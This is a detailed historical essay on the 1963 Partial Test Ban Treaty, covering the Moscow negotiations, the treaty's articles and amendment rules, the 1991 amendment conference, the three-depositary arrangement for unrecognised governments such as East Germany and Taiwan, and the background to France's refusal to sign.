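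Harriman settled both questions on Monday, 22 July. He proposed changing only the English text of the withdrawal clause, replacing "contents" with "subject matter" and "extraordinary circumstances" with "extraordinary events". Gromyko agreed. According to the State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*, Harriman then reminded him that Khrushchev had spoken the day before of Soviet plans to dig canals and reverse a river, and that the Americans were considering a new canal in Panama. Gromyko agreed that any party could propose an amendment to allow such projects, but did not promise to support it.

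The Americans got their right to withdraw, but in Soviet wording that did not mention nuclear explosions. They lost more on peaceful explosions. The original article would have let the three drafting governments approve a project among themselves, but the amendment rule that replaced it also required a majority of all the parties.

### The non-aggression pact becomes a paragraph

Khrushchev set out his case for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact on 15 July. He said a test ban would calm the public's fear of fallout, but both sides had already tested enough to go on building weapons, so the arms race would continue. He admitted that the pact would yield little of substance. He also knew that Western governments objected mainly because they did not recognise East Germany, a Warsaw Pact member, and did not want to do so by signing a document with it. Khrushchev was content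 to leave that to the lawyers, and remarked that the tsar had refused to recognise the United States for 26 years.

Harriman guessed after this first meeting that Khrushchev would sign the test ban without the pact, but he had to wait eight days to find out. On 17 July he said that any such pact must forbid interference with Western access to West Berlin, a condition he had agreed with the British in London. He also took up an idea of Khrushchev's for control posts against surprise attack. Gromyko was greatly disappointed and said these additions would raise the issues of East German sovereignty and the German peace treaty. He later told the envoys that tying Berlin to the pact would kill the pact. Harriman warned Washington that the Soviet side might hold up the test ban to get the pact.

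On 18 July Gromyko called for the test ban and a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact to be signed simultaneously, and Harriman replied that he could not negotiate for NATO's thirteen other members, according to the State Department's *Telegram 211 from Moscow, July 18*. Hailsham said that his government had promised its allies not to do so. The next day Gromyko presented a complete draft of the test ban on the assumption that the non-aggression pact would be concluded at the same time, and he called the pact the main difficulty in the talks.

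In private on 22 July, Hailsham argued the reverse. He said the allies already suspected that Harriman's mission would settle European questions behind their backs, and that a signed test ban would prove the good faith of London and Washington and make the pact easier to sell. Harriman added that the pact would need long negotiations, which would hold up the test ban. Gromyko said only that he would report to his government and did not know what it would decide, Harriman wrote in *Telegram 274 from Moscow, July 23*.

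Harriman reported in *Telegram 295 from Moscow, July 23* that the Soviet government was "prepared not to make one contingent upon other," meaning that the test ban treaty would not depend on a nonaggression pact. Gromyko had first asked whether the American and British governments were ready to continue discussing the pact and to seek an understanding, and both envoys had said yes. Gromyko then handed over a passage for the communiqué, the joint public statement that would accompany the treaty.

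Harriman thought he should accommodate the Soviet side on the wording, since it had just dropped its condition. Kennedy and his advisers disagreed. They believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty and would not break off the talks over a paragraph, and they feared that Gromyko's text would commit them to a pact before they had consulted anyone. The Soviet and American columns below come from Rusk's instruction of 23 July, also titled *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, and the last column comes from the American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations* (1963).

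| Soviet wording | What Washington asked for | Communiqué of 25 July |
|---|---|---|
| "the manner of continuing discussions" | Remove "the manner of" | "continuing discussions" |
| "with the object of achieving agreement" | Remove it, or say "in the hope that agreement satisfactory to all may be achieved" | "with the purpose of achieving agreement satisfactory to all participants" |
| "An exchange of views" on measures "leading to" less tension and "affecting" the two alliances | Remove it, or say "a brief exchange of views" and "directed at", without the alliances | "A brief exchange of views", "directed at a relaxation of tension" |

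In the communiqué's passage on a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, Gromyko kept wording that stated a purpose, where Washington had been willing to express only a hope. The rest of the passage followed American preferences, and the three governments promised only to inform and consult their allies.

### The last afternoon

By 25 July the ministers disagreed only about how an unrecognised government could join. Harriman and Gromyko had exchanged letters on this, but each found the other's unacceptable and both withdrew their letters. Hailsham learned of the American letter only after Harriman had delivered it. Harriman's *Telegram 333 from Moscow, July 25* reports that Hailsham told the other two he was angry because he liked to be consulted, and that he wanted nothing to do with any letters or drafts.

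Harriman also raised a concern of Kennedy's lawyers and advisers about the treaty's wording. To cover peaceful explosions, the treaty now banned weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion". Ball feared that some Americans would take this to forbid the use of nuclear weapons in war, though Rusk found the point far-fetched. When Harriman explained that the treaty would not limit self-defence, Gromyko looked baffled and said that it dealt with tests.

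The ministers reached an oral understanding on unrecognised governments, and Harriman proposed meeting again the next day, once Washington had approved it. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide on his team, suggested telephoning instead. According to Harriman's *Personal Notes on Meeting with Gromyko, July 25*, Kennedy was on another line with Macmillan when Kaysen called the White House. McGeorge Bundy interrupted them, heard the understanding read out twice, and came back to say, "Okay—when will you initial it?" Officials released the texts at 7.15 that evening.

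### Why it took only ten days

A table of three obviously made that telephone call easier, but after the failure at Geneva it cannot be the whole explanation.

The scope of the talks had also narrowed before Harriman left for Moscow. On 2 July Khrushchev dropped his demand for a halt to underground tests, which put a partial ban without inspections within reach. As late as a meeting on 13 June, American officials had listed a partial ban as only one of four possible subjects for Moscow, and the Pentagon preferred an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21* recounts that Harriman was not optimistic at that meeting and that others doubted a partial ban would do much to stop the spread. The idea got much more serious attention after Khrushchev's Berlin speech. Harriman narrowed the agenda further in Moscow on 18 July, when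 he decided to play down the spread of nuclear weapons because the Soviet side had brushed the subject off and would probably answer with complaints about American weapons in Europe.

The negotiators also had very little new text to write. Khrushchev remarked that the talks had been going on for "five or six years". As Harriman and Fisher set out in *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18*, the drafting committee worked from the preamble and six articles of the August 1962 draft. By its first day of work, only two of those articles were in serious dispute. New language took longer to agree. Gromyko's draft of 19 July added a passage to Article I about how a future comprehensive ban would treat underground explosions that leak. Harriman resisted it the next day, saying that Washington had studied each phrase for months. The two sides needed long discussion on two separate days and a recess to agree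 on a sentence. Still, a finished text was not enough by itself, since the same draft had got nowhere at Geneva.

Another explanation is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The crisis probably made both leaders more willing to deal with each other, but it did not remove the main obstacle, the number of inspections, and talks on that broke down three months later. Khrushchev did not bring up the crisis in his long conversation with the envoys on 15 July. He talked about Kennedy's speech of 10 June, which he called wise and brave, though he complained that no deeds had followed.

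Soviet interests explain more, because Khrushchev gave up both the halt to underground tests and the link to the non-aggression pact. He told the envoys that his country had enough missiles, that he would cut spending on them with or without an agreement, and that he meant to put 5.8 billion roubles into the fertiliser industry. Harriman suspected that he also wanted to isolate China, but in his *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* of 18 July he called this theory "too nebulous" to guide tactics. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18* records that Kennedy's advisers, meeting at the White House that day, agreed that the Soviets wanted a treaty and would accept American terms if the Americans waited. Some of them thought the delegation in Moscow had "pact fever". The Soviet retreat five days later supports their reading.

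The effect of limiting the talks to three powers is clearest in what they left out. The ministers quickly settled the matters their own governments could decide and put off the non-aggression pact, which needed the consent of absent allies. The allies' absence does not fully explain the delay, since Washington had its own reasons to avoid the pact and had put it last on the agenda before seeing a draft. But it gave Harriman a true and convenient reason to refuse. The three powers also dropped France from the text and promised to talk to it later, which they could not have done with a French delegate in the room.

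The other members of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee were waiting for news of the talks. On 23 July William Foster told Kennedy that the Soviet side wanted to postpone the committee's summer session in Geneva, while many members, Canada above all, wanted to meet, discuss the talks and prepare a report for the United Nations. Kennedy sided with those members. By then the treaty text was nearly final, and the committee could discuss it but not change it.

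## What the treaty says and which powers the three drafters kept

Rusk, Gromyko and Home signed the treaty on 5 August 1963. It has a preamble and five articles and fills about two printed pages. The National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* reproduces the American copy. In the preamble, the three governments call themselves the Original Parties and set out two aims that go well beyond a ban on tests in three environments: general disarmament and an end to all nuclear tests "for all time". The preamble sets no deadline for either aim, though the governments say they are "determined to continue negotiations" on the second.

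### Article I: the ban

Each party undertakes "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water at any place under its "jurisdiction or control". A government that never tests could still break this promise by letting someone else test on its land. Ardenia, the imaginary republic with no nuclear programme, could not lease an island to a nuclear power for an atmospheric test. The word "control" extends the duty to places a state runs but does not own.

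According to Atomic Archive, George Ball explained to Kennedy that the ban also covers peaceful explosions because they would be difficult to tell from weapon tests without additional controls. As Ball had foreseen, the phrase "any other nuclear explosion" raised the question in the Senate of whether the treaty also outlawed nuclear weapons in war. William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, answered that "it is not a ban-the-bomb treaty", according to the Congressional Record's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. He relied on testimony from Rusk and McNamara and on the Soviet government's reply to a similar criticism from China. No article mentions war, so this reading depends on the treaty's title and on what the governments declared about it.

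Underground explosions fall under the ban only if they cause "radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the state where they take place. The drafters set no minimum amount. Read strictly, the treaty prohibits a test that sends a trace of debris across the border but allows one that leaks far more inside the country, even if it harms people living nearby. The rule favours large countries, which can test far from their borders.

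Some underground tests vented radioactive debris. The National Security Archive, an American research group that publishes declassified documents, found a State Department paper describing a tacit "gentleman's agreement against publicizing venting incidents" between the United States and the Soviet Union. Publicity would have fed criticism of all nuclear testing, which worried Washington more than Moscow. The treaty's debris rule also protected every other state's territory, but the treaty gave those states no way to learn about leaks the two governments kept quiet.

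The subparagraph on debris ends with the sentence that had taken Harriman and Gromyko two days to agree on. It provides that the rule is "without prejudice" to a later treaty banning all tests. Without that sentence, a government could have argued that the parties had permanently accepted contained underground tests by banning only those that leaked debris.

### The duty not to help

The second paragraph of Article I forbids a party to cause, encourage or "in any way" take part in a banned explosion "anywhere", no matter who sets it off. A state outside the treaty could still test in the air, but no party could lend it an island, a ship or a team of technicians for the purpose. Kennedy used this as an argument for the treaty. In his message to the Senate, quoted in Time's *To Govern Is to Choose*, he conceded that the treaty could not wholly prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, but pointed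 out that "it prohibits assistance to testing in these environments by others".

The treaty still allowed states to help each other with contained underground tests, and Britain used American help for decades. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history of the comprehensive test ban, describes a British test at the American site in Nevada as late as November 1990. Four protesters hiked for three days to reach the spot, and a camera caught them six minutes before the explosion was due. The test went ahead several hours later.

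The drafters did not define when a state that observes another country's test and benefits from it becomes a participant. In the early 1970s the US Defense Department monitored France's atmospheric tests in the Pacific, partly to keep track of French capabilities. According to the National Security Archive, the State Department thought in 1972 that this programme might have violated the treaty. But every government that can detect other countries' tests monitors them, and the 1963 treaty would be unworkable without that monitoring.

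### Article II: amendment, with numbers

Any party can propose an amendment by sending the text to the three depositaries, which must circulate it to all the other parties. If one-third of the parties ask for a conference, the depositaries must call one and invite every party. An amendment then needs the votes of a majority of all the parties, including all three Original Parties, followed by ratification by a majority that also includes all three.

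The table applies these rules to 126 parties.

| Support among 126 parties | Result |
|---|---|
| 42 ask for a conference | The depositaries must convene it |
| 63 vote for an amendment, including the three Original Parties | It fails by one vote |
| 64 vote for it, including the three | The parties have approved it |
| 125 vote for it, but one Original Party does not | It fails |
| 64 deposit ratifications, including the three | It binds all 126 |

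An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, so abstaining or not attending has the same effect as voting against. Any of the three Original Parties can block an amendment by abstaining, or by voting for it and then never ratifying it.

The last row matters most for ordinary members. Suppose Ardenia votes against an amendment that 64 others approve and ratify. The amendment still binds Ardenia unless it leaves the treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union can never be bound by an amendment they oppose. The three can therefore block changes they dislike and, with the support of 61 other governments, impose changes on the remaining 62.

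Gromyko had accepted the three-way veto on the first day of drafting, and Kennedy used it to reassure opponents of the treaty, who feared that a president might later tighten it on his own authority. At a news conference he gave a "categorical assurance" that nobody could amend the treaty without the consent of the three basic signatories, and that the United States would not agree to an amendment without the Senate's consent. Since approval takes two-thirds of the senators voting, 34 senators could block a change that every other party wanted, even if all 100 voted.

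### Articles III to V: joining, leaving and languages

Article III opens the treaty to "all States", without requiring good behaviour, an invitation or a vote by existing members. The treaty needed only the three drafters' ratifications to enter into force, so no other government could delay it. By contrast, the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. Patricia Lewis, a former director of the United Nations' disarmament research institute, writes in her foreword to Johnson that 148 states had ratified by the end of 2008, but nine of the 44 had not, which left the treaty "in limbo".

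The same article makes the three drafters the depositaries. Most of their work is clerical. They record who joins, register the treaty with the United Nations and pass on requests for conferences. But a depositary also has to decide whose papers to accept, and that had caused trouble on the last afternoon in Moscow because Washington did not recognise some of the governments likely to send them.

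Article IV gives the treaty unlimited duration and gives every party the same right to withdraw, which Harriman had obtained by giving up the article on peaceful explosions. A state may withdraw if it "decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests in danger. It does not have to name the events, and no court or conference can overrule its decision. It must give all the other parties three months' notice.

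Article II requires the votes of all three Original Parties, named in the preamble, to amend the treaty. It does not cover the withdrawal of one of them. If one withdrew, it could no longer vote, and on a literal reading nobody could amend the treaty again.

Article V makes the English and Russian texts equally authentic. There is no authentic text in French, Spanish or Chinese, the other official languages of the United Nations at the time, so most governments that joined had to rely on a translation without legal force. Each depositary's copy names its own government first. The English and Russian texts do not match exactly, because Harriman's final changes to the withdrawal clause, on 22 July, applied only to the English.

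### Equal duties, unequal powers

The treaty restricts nuclear testing by the three drafters on the same terms as every other party. Each party has one vote on amendments and may withdraw on three months' notice. The drafters did keep more control over the treaty itself. It could take effect only after all three had ratified it, each of them can veto amendments, and they keep its records.

The treaty is less equal in practice. A ban that permits underground tests restricts a government least if it has long experience of them, and in 1963 only the United States had that. A state with no bomb gave up tests it could not conduct, while a state about to acquire one lost the cheaper way to test. Other governments could remove this difference by banning underground tests too, but only through an amendment under Article II, which any of the three drafters could veto, or a separate treaty, which any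 of them could decline to join.

The treaty also lacks much of what later readers expect in an arms control agreement. It provides for no organisation, regular meetings of the parties, inspectors or complaints procedure, so a party that suspects a violation can only protest or leave. It sets no penalty for violating the treaty or for not joining it.

The parties also promise one another no money, technology or protection. Ardenia would gain a vote and a seat at any conference, but it would benefit from the cleaner air whether or not it joined. A reluctant government therefore has little incentive to join. Membership is also very little burden, since a member pays no dues and admits nobody to its territory.

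### The 1991 Amendment Conference

Article II was seriously tested only once, 25 years after the treaty took effect. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators from many countries, noticed that a third of the parties could force the nuclear powers to attend a conference on a comprehensive ban. The network drafted the amendment itself, according to its *Annual Report 1991*. The proposal would extend the 1963 ban to all environments, and a London group of verification specialists wrote a protocol on how to check compliance. In August 1988 Indonesia, Mexico, Peru, Sri Lanka, Venezuela and Yugoslavia submitted the proposal to the depositaries.

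Unlike a new treaty, an amendment to the 1963 treaty would have entered into force for every party at once, including India, Israel and Pakistan, without waiting for each to sign. Those three could have avoided it only by announcing their withdrawal. But France and China had never joined, and both were still testing underground, so even a successful amendment would have left them free to continue.

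The campaigners spent months collecting requests for a conference. Tanzania and Papua New Guinea took the total past one-third of the parties in March 1989, according to Peace Magazine, which counted 40 countries. The depositaries then had to hold the conference, but Article II sets no date for one, and almost two years passed before it met. Schrag recounts in *The Year of Skirmishes*, a chapter on the campaign, that the three depositaries sent out their formal invitations the day before a United Nations committee was due to vote on a resolution by the Mexican diplomat Miguel Marín Bosch. The treaty has no budget to pay for a conference. In December 1989 the UN General Assembly (1989) voted 127 to 2, with 22 abstentions, to recommend that the parties share the cost on the United Nations' usual scale, and it proposed a timetable.

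The treaty's amendment conference ran from 7 to 18 January 1991 in New York, according to the United Nations' *Amendment Conference of the States Parties to the Treaty* (1991). About a hundred parties attended, and Ali Alatas of Indonesia presided. Britain sent two officials from its disarmament delegation in Geneva and two from its mission in New York, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament. Few newspapers paid attention, because the Gulf War was imminent and began before the conference ended.

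The United States and Britain had made clear beforehand that they would block any amendment banning underground tests, so a vote on the amendment would have failed. Johnson describes a compromise in which Alatas would keep the subject on the diplomatic agenda and might reconvene the conference. It passed by 74 votes to 2. The United States and Britain voted against it, and 19 states, mostly NATO members, abstained.

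The veto did not apply to this decision because the decision did not amend the treaty. Article II requires the consent of the Original Parties for an amendment but does not regulate how a conference runs its own business, so the majority could refuse to let the meeting end for good, but could do no more. The treaty had fewer than 120 parties when the campaign reached its threshold in 1989, so the 74 votes were well above a majority of about 60. Some of the 74 may have been readier to support more talks than the amendment itself. Still, the result makes it likely that, without the veto, the parties would have held a real vote on a comprehensive ban in 1991.

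The United States and Britain opposed both a comprehensive test ban and the use of the 1963 treaty to achieve one. The State Department strongly opposed using the treaty this way. Hansard's *Partial Test Ban Treaty* records the British minister Douglas Hogg telling Parliament that the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva was the best place to discuss testing. The conference works by consensus, so Britain preferred a forum where every member can block a decision to one where only three can. The two governments' objection to the forum is less convincing because neither then wanted a comprehensive ban in any forum, and Britain was still planning tests in Nevada in 1992.

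Supporters continued to pursue the amendment at the United Nations. In December 1991 the General Assembly passed a resolution on it by 110 votes to 2, with 35 abstentions (*Amendment of the Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, 1991). Three years later, in a vote of 116 to 4 with 49 abstentions, the Assembly noted that the conference's president meant to call another special meeting to see whether work could resume (UN General Assembly, 1994).

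Johnson thinks the open-ended conference gave Alatas and his allies useful leverage over the next few years. She ran Greenpeace's test-ban campaign at the time, and groups like hers had helped bring about the conference. Her history gives much more space to other causes of the testing moratoria of 1991 and 1992: protests in Kazakhstan, the French Greens' success in regional elections, and a clause that American senators attached to a spending bill. Negotiations on a comprehensive ban opened in Geneva in January 1994, in the forum that Britain had preferred. They produced a separate treaty in 1996, which each government had to join for itself.

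## How governments that did not recognise each other could all join

Article III opens the treaty to "all States", but the three drafters disagreed about which governments represented states. Germany and China each had two rival governments. The Soviet Union recognised East Germany, while the United States and Britain dealt only with West Germany, which claimed to speak for all Germans. Moscow and London recognised the People's Republic, which had governed the Chinese mainland since 1949. Washington recognised Chiang Kai-shek's government, which had fled to Taiwan and still held China's seat at the United Nations. Mongolia, a Soviet ally, had relations with Moscow and London but not with Washington.

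Many treaties of the period avoided such quarrels by inviting only members of the United Nations and its agencies. That would have left out East Germany and the government in Beijing, and Rusk wanted both to join. According to the State Department, he told the American ambassador in Bonn on 24 July that it was "of highest importance" for China, North Vietnam, North Korea, Mongolia and East Germany to join. He added that since the war, governments had often belonged to the same treaty without recognising each other.

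A depositary receives states' ratifications of a treaty. A single depositary would have had to decide for everyone whether East Germany, officially the German Democratic Republic (GDR), was a state. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Germany to the Department of State* records what Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, told the Americans in early August. He said that the Western draft presented in Geneva had only one depositary, and that the Moscow text had three because "one hoped in this way to avoid the GDR recognition problem". Adenauer had not been at the talks, but his explanation fits what happened there. With three depositaries, a government could take its ratification to a capital that recognised it. The draft did not say whether the other two capitals then had to accept it as a member.

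### Two letters that nobody kept

On 23 July both sides expected to initial the treaty within two days. The next day Gromyko raised the consequences of requiring all three depositaries to accept every ratification, and he objected to Chiang by name. This alarmed Washington, because Chiang had strong support in the United States and the Senate had to approve the treaty. Harriman had told Gromyko on 23 July that Kennedy wanted as many Senate votes as he could get, not just the necessary two-thirds.

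On the morning of 25 July Harriman sent Gromyko a letter proposing a procedure he hoped would satisfy both governments. The treaty would bind a government that some of the drafters did not recognise, even if that government did not deposit its ratification in all three capitals. The Soviet side postponed the afternoon meeting twice. Just before it began, at 4.30, Gromyko handed over a reply that rejected any ratification by Chiang.

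Harriman asked to speak in private. He reported to Washington that he had said his position in the Senate would be impossible if the Americans even had Gromyko's letter, and that if he kept it, he would have to reply that the United States would never accept the accession of "Red China". This was probably a bargaining move, since Rusk had called China's membership highly important a day earlier, and Harriman himself said later in the same conversation that Washington would not object if Beijing joined.

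Gromyko replied that his letter only stated what his government had always said. He said the Soviet Union had no diplomatic relations with Franco's Spain or with Portugal but accepted that those governments existed, whereas it did not accept that Chiang's government existed at all. He saw the American letter as an attempt to make Moscow recognise Chiang indirectly. He offered to withdraw his letter if Harriman withdrew his, and both did.

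### Hailsham on votes and vetoes

Hailsham thought Gromyko had a point. A government whose ratification the depositaries accept becomes a party and can vote on amendments, so the Soviet Union would give Chiang a vote by accepting his ratification. Hailsham suggested that an unrecognised government might declare itself bound without becoming a party or getting a vote. If Chiang made such a declaration, Moscow could say it didn't care. Gromyko saw little difference between this and the American idea.

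Harriman then proposed a stricter rule. An unrecognised government would deposit its ratification with a capital that recognised it, and the other two would receive copies. The government would become a party unless either of them sent its copy back. He used Mongolia as his example. Hailsham observed that this would give each drafter a veto over any government it did not recognise. Moscow could then have kept out Taiwan, and Washington could have kept out East Germany, although Harriman had been telling Gromyko he wanted membership to be as wide as possible.

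Gromyko would not accept this in writing either, but he offered an oral understanding. If Chiang sent a ratification to Moscow, the Soviet government would refuse it. If Washington accepted one from him, the Soviet government would consider this unlawful but would make no statement at the time. The same would apply in reverse to East Germany. Moscow would treat it as a party, but Washington would not have to.

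Harriman wanted a version without names to use in the Senate. Gromyko was willing for him to say "x", but pointed out that he had already explained what "x" stood for. When Harriman spoke of "regimes" that the Soviet Union did not recognise, Gromyko remarked that his own side was more reasonable and used the singular. After a recess, Harriman told Gromyko what he planned to say to the senators. Gromyko declined to edit it but confirmed that Washington had the same right as Moscow to refuse governments.

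### The rule, step by step

Harriman and Hailsham agreed on wording for Kaysen to read to Bundy over the telephone. The transcript, State Department's *Telephone Conversation between Bundy and Kaysen, July 25*, has many garbled passages because the line was poor, but the rule itself is fairly clear:

1. A government that one or more of the drafters do not recognise may deposit its ratification with any one of the three.
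2. That depositary may notify the other two. If they accept, the treaty binds the new member without any doubt.
3. Neither of the other two has to accept. If one refuses, the obligation is "not clearly made valid", presumably between the new member and the government that refused.
4. After a refusal, nobody comments further.

Bundy asked whether the procedure left recognition unaffected and whether the United States could accept an unrecognised state on these terms without changing its own position, and Kaysen confirmed both points. Harriman went back to the meeting and, as Kohler, the American ambassador in Moscow, reported, told Gromyko that he had clearance to agree, but none of this was written into the treaty.

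The table applies the rule to the four disputed governments. For a government with two capitals open to it, either was enough.

| Government | Capitals that recognised it in 1963 | Capitals that could refuse notice | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany | Moscow | Washington, London | Signed on 8 August 1963, ratified on 30 December |
| Taiwan | Washington | Moscow, London | Signed on 23 August 1963, ratified on 18 May 1964 |
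| Mongolia | Moscow, London | Washington | Signed in Moscow and London on 8 August 1963, ratified in both in November |
| People's Republic of China | Moscow, London | Washington | Never signed |

Some published lists say Taiwan signed and ratified the treaty in Moscow. This is almost certainly a clerical error for Washington, since Gromyko had said that Moscow would send such papers back. The People's Republic could have joined through Moscow or London. It refused because the nuclear powers could use the treaty to consolidate their monopoly, as its ambassador told the Americans in Warsaw on 7 August (State Department, *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State*, 1963).

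Other governments were also selective about where they joined. South Korea and Spain signed and ratified in Washington and London but not in Moscow. Ukraine and Byelorussia, two Soviet republics with their own seats at the United Nations, did so only in Moscow.

### West German alarm

West Germany had no nuclear weapons to test, but it had spent years persuading other governments not to recognise East Germany. Rusk's telegram of 24 July, meant to calm West Germany, did not calm Adenauer, who thought the treaty would be a "success" for the Soviet Union. According to a summary in the Wilson Center's *US Embassy Bonn Airgram A-250 to State Department* (1963), he told McNamara that signing the same documents as the Soviet zone, his name for East Germany, would amount to recognising it.

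Kennedy took the complaint seriously. The JFK Library's *Germany and Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) describes a long meeting he held with McNamara, Ball and Bundy on 5 August, the day Rusk signed the treaty in Moscow. The State Department's *June–October 1963* notes that a letter from Kennedy to Adenauer went to Bonn the next evening, with instructions to deliver it as soon as possible. Rusk then went to Bonn, and Time's *The Nonsigners* credits his reassurances there with the West German decision to sign.

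The Americans and the West Germans also tried to limit the damage elsewhere. On 9 August the American ambassador in Burma called on his West German colleague to agree on who would speak to the Burmese first, according to a telegram that reached the State Department (1963) that day. The German wanted to explain to the Burmese why not recognising East Germany was different from not recognising one of the two Chinas. The American doubted they would see it that way. According to the telegram, he thought the Burmese, "perhaps more than any other nation", understood a procedure that let the most governments join without raising the question of recognition.

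On 12 August the West German cabinet accepted the treaty on condition that the United States provide guarantees that East Germany would not gain recognition through it, according to the N.Z. Press Assn.'s *Test-Ban Treaty*. That week the Soviet government sent Britain a list of the states that had signed in Moscow, including East Germany. Britain replied on 16 August that it could not accept the notification about East Germany because it did not recognise East Germany as a sovereign state, according to *E. Germany Rejected* (Press, 1963), a short New Zealand newspaper item.

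Britain was applying the third step of the rule. It is doubtful that it also followed the fourth, since newspapers reported its refusal within a day. Gromyko had suggested in Moscow that nobody make any statement when such a case arose. However, Britain spoke only for itself, and it sent its note in reply to a Soviet one.

When West Germany signed the treaty in all three capitals on 19 August, it declared that it still did not recognise East Germany. According to N.Z.P.A.-Reuter's *W. Germany Signs Pact*, the West German envoy in Moscow, Guenther Scholl, sat still when the ceremony ended, then told the surprised Soviet diplomats that he had nothing to say.

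The treaty did not have the legal effect that Adenauer feared, since Britain and the United States did not recognise East Germany until the 1970s. But East Germany gained some standing. The Bundesarchiv's *Dokumente zur Deutschlandpolitik* (1978), a West German government collection of documents, lists the test ban as the first East–West agreement that East Germany co-signed.

### What the device bought and what it cost

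Having three depositaries added few governments that could not have joined otherwise. Of the five that Rusk named on 24 July, only Mongolia and East Germany joined. Mongolia already belonged to the United Nations, so an ordinary invitation would have covered it. Taiwan would also have received one.

The arrangement was more useful to the drafters. Each could tell its own allies and legislators that the treaty was open to the governments it cared about and that it had not recognised any new government. Harriman told Gromyko that Washington was ready to "close its eyes to many things we did not like" if Moscow would do the same. Without the arrangement, the treaty, which was otherwise finished on 25 July, would have been delayed further over a government that had no nuclear weapons.

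This arrangement left it unclear exactly which states had obligations to each other. East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1964), printed the paragraph of Article III that requires the depositaries to inform "all signatory and acceding States" of each new signature. East Germany read this as requiring Britain to send it the same notices as Ardenia, but Britain's position was that East Germany had never signed.

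Governments could also disagree about how many parties the treaty had, which was Hailsham's worry about votes. Suppose everyone agrees that 125 governments belong, and London counts only those, but Moscow also counts East Germany and Washington also counts Taiwan, giving each a total of 126. If 63 of the 125, including the three Original Parties, vote for an amendment, London considers it approved because 63 is a majority of 125. Moscow and Washington require 64 votes, so Moscow considers it approved only if East Germany also voted for it, and Washington only if Taiwan did.

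In practice, disagreement over which governments counted as parties never mattered. Any of the three drafting powers could block an amendment, so the disagreement could change the result only if all three supported the amendment. East Germany no longer existed by the time the parties held their only amendment conference, in January 1991.

The vagueness was also tolerable because a government can keep a promise not to test without dealing with the other parties. When it refrains from testing in the air, it does so toward everyone, including governments that do not recognise it. The treaty has no inspectors and no regular meetings, so East German and American officials never had to admit each other to a site or sit on the same committee. A comprehensive ban with on-site inspections would have forced the parties to confront the question of recognition, because they would have had to decide whose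 inspectors could enter East Germany and with whose permission.

Although the United States switched its recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 1979, it still regards Taiwan as bound by the treaty, and Taiwan has committed itself to keep observing it.

### The same device in 1967 and 1968

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union again served as depositaries for the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Both were open to all states, and governments again joined through the capitals that would accept them. East Germany ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in October 1969, and Taiwan deposited its ratification in Washington three months later. West Germany deposited its ratification in 1975 in London and Washington only, as it had for the test ban.

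Disputed memberships were riskier in these later treaties because the drafters' own ratifications were no longer enough to bring them into force. The Outer Space Treaty needed five ratifications, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty needed those of the three depositaries and 40 other states. If the fortieth had come from East Germany or Taiwan, the depositaries could have disagreed about whether the treaty was in force. The People's Republic joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, depositing its accession in all three capitals, and called Taiwan's 1970 ratification illegal.

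## Why France refused to sign

All three drafters recognised France's government and wanted its signature, so France had none of the difficulties that faced East Germany or Taiwan. On 22 July Gromyko agreed that the three should work together to bring other countries in, but he called France a "special case". According to Harriman's *Telegram 274 from Moscow*, he said France was a nuclear power, though perhaps not a very important one. President Charles de Gaulle announced on 29 July, four days after the negotiators initialled the text, that France would not sign.

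### The French bomb before Moscow

France had been working on nuclear weapons since 1955. In April 1958 the government set 1960 as the deadline for a first test, and de Gaulle, who came to power a few weeks later, kept to it. The planned arsenal was called the *force de frappe*, or strike force. De Gaulle thought a great power had to have such a force under its own command, and that it would let a weaker state deter a stronger one. He also doubted that the United States would always put the defence of Western Europe first, and the Cuban missile crisis strengthened that doubt.

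De Gaulle made his plans for testing plain long before the Moscow talks. In 1961 he told reporters that France would go on testing in the Sahara (de Gaulle, 1961, *Conférence de presse de Charles de Gaulle*). In February 1962 he wrote to Macmillan that France intended to continue its own experiments, and his foreign minister sent the letter on to the French ambassador in Washington (Couve de Murville, 1962). On 27 July 1962 the French defence council decided to build a new test range in Polynesia, in the South Pacific. France needed one because the Évian accords, which ended the Algerian war that year, did not let it keep its Saharan sites for long.

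### The Nassau terms

In December 1962 Kennedy and Macmillan met at Nassau, in the Bahamas. Kennedy promised Britain submarine-launched Polaris missiles if it committed the submarines to NATO. Britain could take the submarines back when its supreme national interests were at stake. Kennedy then cabled de Gaulle an offer on "similar" terms.

The American offer of Polaris missiles to France was similar to the one made to Britain, but not equal. According to TIME's *France*, Britain could fit its own warheads to the missile, while French warheads weighed 1,543 pounds (700 kilograms), about twice what a Polaris could carry. France would need American help to shrink them and to design the submarines, and American law was an obstacle. In *Lettre de Hervé Alphand à Maurice Couve de Murville* (1962), Alphand, the French ambassador in Washington, reported that Kennedy had called the offer an "opening",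 a framework whose contents France could examine and discuss. De Gaulle first replied that the proposal was "interesting and important" but reminded Kennedy of France's "national imperatives". He rejected it at a press conference on 14 January 1963, where he also vetoed Britain's entry into the European Economic Community.

### Ball's case against an offer

In June 1963 Kennedy sent word to Paris that if a test ban seemed near, he would consider it essential for the three Western nuclear powers to discuss it closely. He added that they would have to take account of France's needs, according to the U.S. State Department. By late July a treaty was nearly ready, and his advisers disagreed about how much weight to give those needs.

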